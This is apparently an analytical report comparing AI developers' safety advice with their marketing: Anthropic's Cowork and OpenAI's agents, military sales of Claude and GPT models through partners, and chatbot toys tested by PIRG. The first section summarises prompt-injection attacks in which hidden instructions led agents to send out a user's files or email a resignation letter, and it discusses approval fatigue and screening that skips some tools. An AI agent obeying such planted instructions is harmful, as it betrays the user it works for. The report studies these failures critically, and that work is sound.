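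Whether the budget example contradicts Anthropic's warning depends on what counts as "sensitive". Anthropic suggests pointing Claude at "the folder of regional exports and budget files" and coming back to a spreadsheet with the variances marked. Its warning is about "sensitive information, like financial documents", which makes financial documents an example of what is sensitive, and it does not exempt business files. Anthropic could say that it meant bank statements and tax returns, not office budgets. But a company would normally treat both its latest regional results and its budget as confidential, and Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* tells the university's users to keep "financial records" out of any folder they connect.

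Further down its help page, Anthropic tells users to approve actions manually when a task involves sensitive files. This gives it a better defence, because the instruction would be pointless if users were never supposed to use Cowork on such files. On this reading, Anthropic permits the budget task if users approve actions manually, but the product page mentions approval only as an optional setting. The example would then be an omitted caveat rather than a direct contradiction. The warning also mentions only local files, so its wording doesn't cover a budget folder kept in Google Drive, though its purpose almost certainly does.

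Salary data is sensitive. In *Give Claude more*, a user asks Claude to "Run the merit analysis on this comp data" and write to each employee about their pay. Claude reviews 751 employees, leaves four decisions for a person and drafts 738 letters. Having someone check the drafts reduces the risk of a wrong pay rise but not the risk of a leak.

The conflict over messages is just as plain. In the September example, Claude reads that week's meeting transcripts, posts action items to the team's Slack channel, and reminds people whose items are still open. The task is labeled "Now standing", meaning it will keep running. The October help page rules out scheduling exactly this kind of task. The two copies are about five weeks apart, so Anthropic may have added the advice after it published the example.

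Anthropic could fairly say that a reminder to a colleague is harmless. If so, the help page is too strict in grouping Slack reminders with purchases, and Anthropic should loosen it. A user deciding whether to schedule the reminders now gets opposite answers from the two pages.

The product page's scheduling example is much better. Every Monday, Claude gathers figures on web traffic and signups, builds a deck and saves it for someone to review. The data is low-risk and nothing goes out automatically. But Anthropic also makes a general promise there without stating any limits: "Schedule a task for any cadence, and it runs unattended". This is a dropped caveat, because under the guidance unattended tasks are acceptable only if they avoid sensitive data and actions that are hard to undo.

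Cookies are small files that websites use to recognize someone who has signed in. Cowork's built-in browser starts out separate from the user's browser and logins, which protects the user because an agent that isn't signed in to a bank can do little harm there. Importing cookies gives up part of that protection for convenience. Anthropic's help page singles out sites that handle money or personal information, but Anthropic offers the import without suggesting that users leave those sites out.

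The contract example conflicts with Anthropic's guidance less than it appears to. In a separate help page, *Computer use safety*, the company strongly advises against using computer use for "Handling legal documents or contracts". But in the advertised task, Claude reads agreements from a folder and writes a memo on each for a person to review, which doesn't require operating the screen. A more serious worry is that other companies wrote those agreements, so they could contain hidden instructions. A careful user would limit the actions Claude can take while it reads them.

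The sentence about deletion is an error, and Anthropic has already corrected a similar one on its help page. In October Anthropic told users there that Claude "always asks before permanently deleting files, in any mode". By 24 November it had changed this to a default that does not apply to computer use, and had added that Claude can delete files outside the connected folders through apps the user has approved. On 2 December the unqualified promise was still on the product page. It was also still in one line of the revised help page, where it contradicts two other passages. Someone deciding how much access to grant could easily rely on that promise.

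Another task on Anthropic's September page follows the company's advice. A user asks Claude to update sales records from the week's calls, then adds, "Show me the changes before saving." Claude drafts 11 updates and saves none of them. The other examples leave out this condition, though it would add only six words to each.

Anthropic's tutorials matter more than either advertisement, because people read them while deciding what to connect. *Set up Claude Cowork to work the way you do* tells new users to connect their folder, tools and browser "so Claude can reach what you reach". This is nearly the opposite of making a separate working folder. *Best practices for getting started with Claude Cowork* recommends tasks that involve several files or a whole folder, and calls recurring tasks "the sweet spot".

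The second tutorial also suggests choosing work where the user can tell within 15 seconds whether the result is right. This is a sensible test of quality, but it would not catch a successful attack, because Claude could send a file to a stranger and still produce a correct spreadsheet.

### When the warning left the product page

Anthropic printed the warning about financial documents on the product page itself while Cowork was still a "research preview", a label for products that a company releases early to learn how people use them. The warning was gone by 22 November 2026, when the page had the same text as on 2 December.

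Anthropic dropped the research preview label on 9 April 2026, according to *Anthropic Opens Claude Cowork to All Paid Plans on macOS, Windows* (Abdullahi, 2026). That would have been a natural time to remove the warning too, but the surviving copies of the page don't show exactly when it was removed.

Anthropic kept the same warning on the help page, so it evidently did not think the danger had passed. The removal took the warning away from people who were still deciding whether to use Cowork and what to use it for.

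### PromptArmor's criticism and Anthropic's response

Critics noticed the conflict in the week of the launch. PromptArmor, an AI security company, showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Cowork send a user's confidential files to an attacker. The researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, in October 2025. According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), PromptArmor said Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* summarizes a demonstration from the first 48 hours after the launch and describes the stolen files as financial documents, the example Anthropic used in its warning.

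PromptArmor complained that Anthropic had told people to keep sensitive files away from Cowork "while simultaneously encouraging the use of Cowork to organize your Desktop". The launch post's example, the downloads folder, raises the same problem. Many people's downloads include a bank statement or a tax form, so to follow Anthropic's advice they would have to check the folder themselves before letting Claude tidy it.

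PromptArmor also objected to Anthropic's advice that users watch for "suspicious actions", because Cowork is for people without technical training, who can't be expected to recognize an attack. Margaret Cunningham of the security firm Darktrace similarly argued that people who understand AI well can protect themselves, while others are left disproportionately exposed. Both firms sell security products, but this criticism doesn't depend on how dangerous the flaw was, and it applies to any warning that requires skills its readers don't have.

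Anthropic at first emphasized the user's responsibility for monitoring Claude. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that the company then said it would update Cowork's virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, to restrict its access to sensitive files.

Anthropic's launch post did warn about prompt injection. It also said that Claude could delete files if it misread an instruction, and called agent safety "still an active area of development in the industry". But the post promised that Claude would "ask before taking any significant actions", and in PromptArmor's demonstration the files were extracted without any further approval from the user. By September Anthropic was promising less, writing in *Give Claude more* that Claude "asks before it acts, if you prefer".

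### OpenAI's advice, from ChatGPT agent to Dots

OpenAI gave similar advice before Cowork existed. On 17 July 2025, the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, Sam Altman wrote on X that he would describe it to his own family as experimental and would not yet use it for high-stakes tasks or with a lot of personal information. He recommended giving the agent only the access a task required. His example of a riskier request was telling it to deal with overnight emails without asking any questions.

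OpenAI again advised against broad requests of this kind in October 2025, the month it launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. It repeated the advice that December in a post on defending Atlas against prompt injection, where it also described an attack that its automated testing had found. A user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI said it had since strengthened the agent against such attacks.

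The attack in that example succeeded even though the user had made a narrow request. Specific instructions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, and OpenAI has not claimed otherwise.

As of 28 November 2026, OpenAI still warned people on its prompt injection page against giving open-ended instructions about email, and told them to "ask your agent to do specific things".

By then OpenAI was selling more ambitious agents called Dots, which it launched in September 2026 for its more expensive plans and described as "built to handle everything". Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) that Dots can proactively browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 28 October describe a test version in which the agent texts the user first. On 19 November, OpenAI began giving the agent its own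 tab in the phone app, starting with adults on the Pro plan, and on 2 December it opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month.

The slogan "Built to handle everything" does not directly contradict the advice, because it describes the range of things the agent can do, and a careful user could hand over everything in their life one specific task at a time. The same is true of a remark by Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees OpenAI's core product. *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*, published by PYMNTS, quotes him from the Financial Times as saying the company wanted to build a personal agent that could help "across everything in your life". To contradict the advice directly, OpenAI would have to show someone telling the agent to sort out their whole inbox as it sees fit.

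The way Dots work is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's advice. An agent that acts on its own initiative needs some general permission, such as to monitor the user's email and help where it can, and this is the wide latitude OpenAI advises against giving. Users can still follow part of the guidance by limiting which accounts they connect and reading each confirmation carefully, but they can't give specific instructions for an action the agent initiates. Promoting this ability without the condition that makes it safer would be a dropped caveat, and the December extension exposed many more people to it.

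OpenAI has also promoted an example close to Anthropic's budget folder. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser* lists "analyzing budget variance" among the uses OpenAI suggested for ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks. This example doesn't contradict OpenAI's advice on prompt injections, which doesn't single out financial documents. The advice is only to limit the agent's access to what the task needs, which in this case includes the budget. Anthropic looks worse in this comparison partly because it gave clearer advice.

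### Whether better defences have overtaken the advice

Both developers can argue that their warnings describe an older, weaker product. Altman's July 2025 caution included the word "yet", and the companies have since added several protections, each of which addresses a different part of the problem.

Isolation limits what an attacker's code can damage. Anthropic runs each Cowork session in an environment that can't reach the user's home or office network, and deletes the environment afterwards. However, Anthropic acknowledges on the help page that isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does" through the access the user has granted. It would do little to protect the budget files, which the user has deliberately shared with Claude.

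Approval prompts let a person stop a bad action only if that person is paying attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reported that Claude Code users had approved about 93% of the requests they saw, and that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Most of those requests were presumably fine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but it fits the fatigue that Salerno and colleagues described. It also gave Anthropic a good reason to look for something better than approval prompts.

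Anthropic had software screen the actions instead. This removes the tedium, but in Cowork the screening skips connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector marks them as destructive.

OpenAI has taken a different approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting it announced in February 2026. The setting restricts ChatGPT's contact with the outside world, for example by limiting web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that hidden instructions have fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI said it was meant for a small group of people at unusual risk and that most users didn't need it. Because the setting works by switching off abilities, it is an awkward way to protect an agent whose appeal is how much it can do.

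Measured attack rates are the best test of whether the old advice still matters. Anthropic has reported a success rate of about 1% for prompt injections after its defences, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. That sounds low, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A newer result looks much better. Anthropic hired the firm Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode, where software screening replaces approval prompts. The testers tried each of 72 scenarios ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded.

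By a common statistical rule of thumb, if none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be up to about 3/*n*, or 0.4% for 720 attempts. But the ten tries at each scenario are not really independent. If they mostly turn out alike, *n* is closer to 72, which raises the upper limit to about 4%. Neither figure applies to attacks unlike the ones in the test.

Rehberger then tried a different attack. Writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), he reported in August in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an ordinary request to summarize a web page could lead Claude Code to run an attacker's code, with a success rate of 60% to 80% in a small sample. He tailored the attack to the target, so the result doesn't show how often users will encounter a successful attack. It does show that the success rate can be 0.00% for one set of attacks and very high for another, and real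 attackers will look for attacks that work.

According to Constantin's *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (2026), Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed. That reply does not support the argument that the warnings are obsolete, because if an agent can run a stranger's code while working as designed, users still need to be careful about what else it can reach.

These tests covered Claude Code, and Cowork could do better or worse. Anthropic built Cowork on the same foundations and also screens its actions, but Cowork's isolated environment should make an attacker's code less damaging than it would be on a programmer's own computer. OpenAI gives no success rate on its prompt injection page, so outsiders can't judge from it whether the advice still applies to Dots.

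OpenAI's page seems partly out of date. It still recommends a setting in Atlas, which the company has deprecated, and it does not mention Dots. Someone who bought a Dot in December would find advice there for an older product.

Anthropic can't plausibly blame neglect for its wording on financial documents. That wording has been in *Using Cowork safely* since at least 10 February 2026, the date of one copy of the page, and Anthropic has revised much of the text around it. Between October and November it added the exceptions on deletion and on "Always allow" tools, both of which make the guidance more cautious. If Anthropic now thinks budget files are safe to share, it could change the sentence the next time it edits the page.

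## Military sales through partners: OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers often sell to governments through other companies, whose rules may differ from their own. In 2023 Microsoft suggested that the US Defense Department use OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, to help train battlefield software, although OpenAI banned military use at the time. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the military through partners such as Palantir, a data analysis company, on looser terms than it gives ordinary customers. When the Pentagon demanded even looser terms, Anthropic refused, and by October 2026 it had lost the military's business.

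### How a model reaches a government

Amazon sold Rekognition directly to police, so Amazon's own terms applied. In a sale through a partner, the developer licenses its model to a cloud provider or software company, which runs it on servers that meet the government's security rules, often inside its own product. That company may be the only one that has a contract with the agency.

Selling through partners saves time, because partners like Palantir already have security approvals that a young AI company lacks. Palantir offered Claude in an environment rated Impact Level 6, which the Defense Department reserves for data critical to national security, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models*. Anthropic got its own top-secret clearance only after 18 months of vetting.

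The contracts determine whose usage policy the agency must follow. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) reports that Microsoft said its own policies would apply if the Pentagon used DALL-E under a Microsoft contract. Anthropic instead required its partners to accept a version of its own policy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

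| | DALL-E, as Microsoft proposed in 2023 | Claude, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Supplier to the Pentagon | Microsoft | Partners including Palantir, with AWS as host |
| Usage policy that applies | Microsoft's | Anthropic's, with fewer restrictions than usual |
| Can the developer see how the Pentagon uses it? | Never tested, as no use followed | No |

### The DALL-E slide

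In October 2023, a Microsoft employee gave a presentation called "Generative AI with DoD Data" at an AI training seminar in Los Angeles for the Defense Department. One page listed "common" federal uses of OpenAI's models. An entry on computer vision suggested "Using the DALL-E models to create images to train battle management systems."

A battle management system gives commanders an overview of the fighting and helps them coordinate troops, artillery and air strikes. The slide did not explain how DALL-E would help, but The Intercept took it to mean that DALL-E would create synthetic training data. Software that recognizes tanks from the air, for example, must be trained on many pictures of tanks, which DALL-E could generate. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and former OpenAI contractor, doubted this would work because DALL-E's images were so inaccurate.

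At the time, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. Microsoft's slide directly contradicted the policy of the company that made the product.

Microsoft told The Intercept that it had pitched the idea but nobody had acted on it. It called the entry an example of "potential use cases" and did not explain why the slide used the word "common". Its better defence is that its own policies would have governed the sale, and the pitch was consistent with its open promotion of military uses of AI. But a Pentagon official who saw the slide and then looked up DALL-E on OpenAI's website would have found that OpenAI prohibited the use Microsoft was offering.

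OpenAI said that it had no part in the presentation, had sold nothing to the Defense Department and had not discussed these uses with defence agencies. No evidence contradicts this. However, its spokesperson cited the policy as worded in April 2024, which prohibited developing weapons, injuring people or destroying property. OpenAI did not mention the broader policy that was in force when Microsoft gave the presentation.

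OpenAI had also presented at the seminar, where companies described what they could offer the Pentagon. The old ban was listed under activities with a high risk of physical harm, and much of the Pentagon's paperwork carries no such risk, so the presentation is less inconsistent with the ban than it sounds.

### OpenAI's policy change

OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its policy on 10 January 2024, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported two days later. OpenAI kept a rule against using its service to harm people, with "develop or use weapons" as an example. It did not announce the removal, and described the rewritten policy as "clearer" and "more readable".

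When reporters asked, OpenAI said it wanted to allow some national security work. It was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, encourage new tools for securing open-source software. Verdict quotes a spokesperson as saying it "was not clear" whether the old policy permitted such work.

That is a sensible reason to change the policy, since a ban that might stop a company from fixing security flaws is too broad. But OpenAI could have added an exception for defensive work. Deleting the ban allowed for much more, and calling the new policy clearer was misleading. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology and war, predicted that OpenAI would now be able to support military operations as long as it did not help develop weapons in a narrow sense. Even the DALL-E proposal was arguably allowed under the new wording, because software that coordinates air strikes is not obviously a weapon.

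Three months after Microsoft's presentation, OpenAI ended the contradiction by deleting the rule. The public learned of the presentation three months later.

### Claude through Palantir

Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership with AWS on 7 November 2024. A copy of the press release, TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024), describes Claude running inside Palantir's products "to support government operations". Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) lists processing large amounts of complex data and identifying patterns among the advertised tasks.

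By January 2026, the military version of Anthropic's policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision.

The advertised tasks fit that policy, so the announcement does not count as a gap. Someone who read only Anthropic's ordinary policy would have misunderstood what the military could do with Claude, but Anthropic wrote the ordinary policy for other customers.

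Anthropic had little power to enforce the two bans, because a contract term relies on the customer to obey it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic hands over a finished model and cannot afterwards change it, switch it off or read the military's prompts. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene in harmful use. In 2025 it refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, only records risk scores for prompts, and Anthropic cannot see those scores.

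### The dispute over two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but not the two bans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic was also concerned that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Customers expect a manufacturer to advise them on its product's reliability, but the surveillance concern is mostly a view about what the law should be, and the Pentagon had more reason to resent hearing that from a supplier.

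The Pentagon held that the government decides which lawful operations to carry out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a ban.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, probably the raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the raid was a source of friction at the time. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, and said publicly that the company had never objected to any particular operation.

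Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, makes the Pentagon's case well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when the supplier of an essential system "reserves control over lawful military uses". Commanders have good reason to want to avoid contract disputes during a battle.

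This is a strong reason to buy from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch. Hegseth went much further by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. He also announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

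| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 27 February | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces the designation |
| 26 March | A federal court in California blocks these measures for the time being |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a parallel designation under another law |
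| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the parallel designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about whether the fear of sabotage was reasonable. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. She noted that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the Washington majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

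Lack of access is only a partial reply to Katsas, because a company could alter a model before handing it over. A better reply is that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. Those tests might miss carefully hidden behaviour, but the same would be true of any other developer's model.

The Washington decision allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Seventeen former officials, including national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, urged the court to reconsider, Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

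Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. It told the California court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", though a large estimate helped its case in the lawsuit.

### OpenAI's contract and Claude's replacement

Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. Sam Altman had said during the dispute that he shared Anthropic's "red lines", according to an NPR caption quoted in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Expands Context on Anthropic-Pentagon Feud*. But Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

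Both could be true if OpenAI relied on existing law or technical safeguards to enforce the limits. In a memo leaked to the news site The Information, Amodei told his staff that the agreed safeguards were "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his opinion is not strong evidence. Outsiders would need the full contract and a way to test the safeguards to know whether he was right.

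By September 2026, OpenAI's models were running in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and intelligence software for the military. Michael said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic", and that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was faster than both (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven is broadly the same kind of software as the battle management systems on Microsoft's slide. OpenAI went from banning military use to supplying models for such a system in less than three years.

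According to the Korean news report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, about two months later than planned.

### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth announced the designation. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

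Officials speaking on the record have confirmed some of Claude's role. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to begin moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran. In September, Michael said the military had moved all its Maven work off Claude "months ago", which means Claude had been part of Maven.

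Claude's role there is known only from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude to select targets, and sources told the Washington Post that Maven produced precise coordinates and ranked targets by importance. Scientific American describes a more modest role, in which Claude summarized information and could not "pull a trigger". Trump's ban gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, so using it in the first days of the war was not a breach, although Futurism's *Killer Claude*, which summarizes the Journal and Post reports, suggests that the military was struggling to comply.

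On the first day of the war, two American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 123 children. Bloomberg reported, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, that the causes included outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays that account, but its headline overstates the role of AI, which was only one of several reported causes. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the underlying error was that the military had not updated its records to reflect changes at the site.

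Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). In November, Iran accused the United States of using both Maven and Claude in its attacks (International Business Times, *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War*, 2026). The accusation adds little, because US officials had already confirmed the use of Anthropic's products, and Iran's government is a party to the war.

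Based on the known facts, the military did not break Anthropic's policy. The policy banned weapons that attack without a human decision, so it allowed a system that proposes targets for an officer to approve.

How much Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons protects anyone depends on how carefully the officer checks each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, though each decision could have taken longer because many people would have worked at once and planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war. Still, former officials told O'Connor that the people behind these systems may be unable to keep up. If the reports about Minab are right, a person approved the strike while relying too heavily on the software, a danger the ban did not cover.

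### Whether a usage policy survives a partnership

These cases can be read as showing that partnerships weaken usage policies. The DALL-E presentation fits this reading well, because OpenAI's ban on military use would not have applied to a sale by Microsoft, whose own policy would have replaced it. Anthropic also permitted offensive hacking through its partners, and offered to remove most of the remaining restrictions when the Pentagon pressed it.

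Anthropic's refusal can also be read the opposite way, as evidence that a policy can bind even when keeping it loses money. Anthropic turned down a large customer and risked far more revenue to keep two limits that it had no technical means of enforcing. The Pentagon's reaction suggests that the limits mattered to it as well. A customer planning to ignore a contract term in secret would have little reason to spend months trying to remove it. In his own memo, Michael defended the disputed operation as "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service", so officials apparently checked what the terms allowed. The Pentagon may also have objected on principle to any supplier setting conditions, which would explain the dispute even if it had no plans to violate either limit.

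The second reading is right about Anthropic's conduct, but there is no evidence that the limits ever prevented a particular attack or act of surveillance. They also covered only Claude, so the Pentagon could replace it with models from companies that, according to Hegseth, had never raised the same concerns. Within months it had done so in Maven.

A developer that wants its policy to apply when a partner sells its model has to write the policy into the partner's contract, as Anthropic did and OpenAI apparently did not in 2023. Even then, outsiders cannot check whether the customer complies. The public knows about the military version of Anthropic's policy mainly because the company went to court, and the judge's summary does not give the full text. Nobody outside the government and its contractors can see what the military asked Claude to do. The risk scores that Claude Gov records might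 show whether any requests came close to violating the two bans. Anthropic cannot read those scores, but the Pentagon's inspector general or a congressional committee could ask for them.

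## Chatbots in children's toys

In 2025, OpenAI told a consumer group that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. At the time, one of those models was running a talking teddy bear made by the toymaker FoloToy. As with military sales, OpenAI depended on another company to apply its rules.

### Age limits and the rules for businesses

OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok, set a minimum age of 13 for their chatbots, while Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18, according to NBC News' December 2025 report *AI kids' toys talk about sex*. ChatGPT's minimum was still 13 in November 2026. Google also set 13 as the usual minimum for Gemini, but in 2025 it began letting younger children use it through accounts their parents manage.

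These limits apply to people who use the developer's own chatbot. A toymaker instead pays to connect its product to the underlying model, and different rules apply:

- OpenAI's usage policies required businesses to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to graphic sexual or violent content.
- Anthropic lets children use versions of its models that a business has modified with safeguards.
- Google's 2025 terms for developers using Gemini were the strictest, ruling out services directed at under-18s.

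A developer that sets one age limit for its chatbot and another for a toy built on the same model doesn't necessarily contradict itself, because they are different products. Anthropic's position is consistent as written, since Claude is for adults and children may use a product with more protection.

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI about other businesses using its models in children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, but also confirmed that children under 13 may not use any of its models. Taken literally, that means a six-year-old who talks to a toy running on GPT-4o is breaking OpenAI's rules, and the toymaker is selling a product that its intended users aren't allowed to use. OpenAI probably meant that young children can't have accounts. If so, it should have said that,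 because its answer contradicts its practice of supplying toymakers.

### What PIRG found in 2025

PIRG bought four toys for its November 2025 report. One, Robot MINI, could not stay connected to the internet long enough to be tested. The researchers asked the other three about dangerous objects and adult subjects, and also looked at privacy, parental controls and features that encourage a child to keep playing. They raised adult subjects early in some conversations and later in others, which lasted from ten minutes to an hour. For toys with an age setting, they reported results with the age set to five.

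| Toy and maker | Advertised ages | Model | Questions about dangerous objects | Adult subjects in long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, a rocket by Curio | 3–12 | Unclear; Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI and Perplexity | Refused most, but located plastic bags | Kept to clear limits |
| Miko 3, a robot by Miko | 5–10 | Unclear | Refused most, but located plastic bags and matches | Remembered too little for a long conversation |
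| Kumma, a bear by FoloToy | None given | OpenAI's GPT-4o by default | Located knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed sexual subjects in detail |

(Curio's Grok has no connection with xAI's model of the same name.)

All three toys tended to deflect adult subjects when the researchers raised them early in a conversation. Kumma's protections failed as the conversation went on. It responded to a single sexual term with explicit detail, then introduced sexual themes that the researchers had not mentioned. Kumma also gave instructions for lighting a match, but it was then running on a model that FoloToy let users select, made by the French company Mistral.

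OpenAI had already acknowledged this weakness in August 2025, when it said its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". This could easily cause trouble in a toy made for conversation, since a child may talk to it all afternoon.

Murray and colleagues were adults looking for failures, and they concede that a child is unlikely to ask about sex the way they did. The answers about knives and matches are more worrying, because a young child could easily ask where to find them. The toys also sometimes answered the same question differently, so the findings show that these failures can happen but not how often.

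### Kumma's suspension and return

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its findings, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a December 2025 news article. FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and carried out what it called an internal safety audit. The bear was soon back on sale, and when PIRG tested it again that December, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual practices.

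The improvement lasted. When PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). PIRG could only test the bear from the outside, so its results don't show whether FoloToy switched to a better model, added stricter filters or did both.

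The Kumma case is the best evidence that a developer can enforce its rules on a toymaker. OpenAI could cut off FoloToy's access, whereas Anthropic could not cut off the military's once it had handed over a model. But OpenAI had told PIRG, a consumer group, that it monitors its services for violations, and it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had bought the bear and published the bear's responses. Either the monitoring missed conversations like PIRG's or OpenAI was slow to act on them.

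Other toymakers have done worse. In the 2026 tests, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny both gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous household items. As with Kumma a year earlier, their filters became less reliable as conversations continued. Alilo advertises its bunny for children as young as three. It had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after PIRG found similar problems with the bunny in December 2025.

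Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys that PIRG had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). Other chatbot toys remained on sale, and on 23 November more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of those for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. The group had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many of the listings contradicted their own stated age range of 16 to 18 by promoting the toy for children as young as three.

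Amazon replied that it requires outside sellers to follow the law. eBay made a similar statement about itself, and neither company promised in its statement to suspend sales.

### How developers vet toymakers

PIRG signed up for access to AI models as a developer and reported the results in March 2026. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. Only Anthropic asked whether PIRG planned to build a product for minors.

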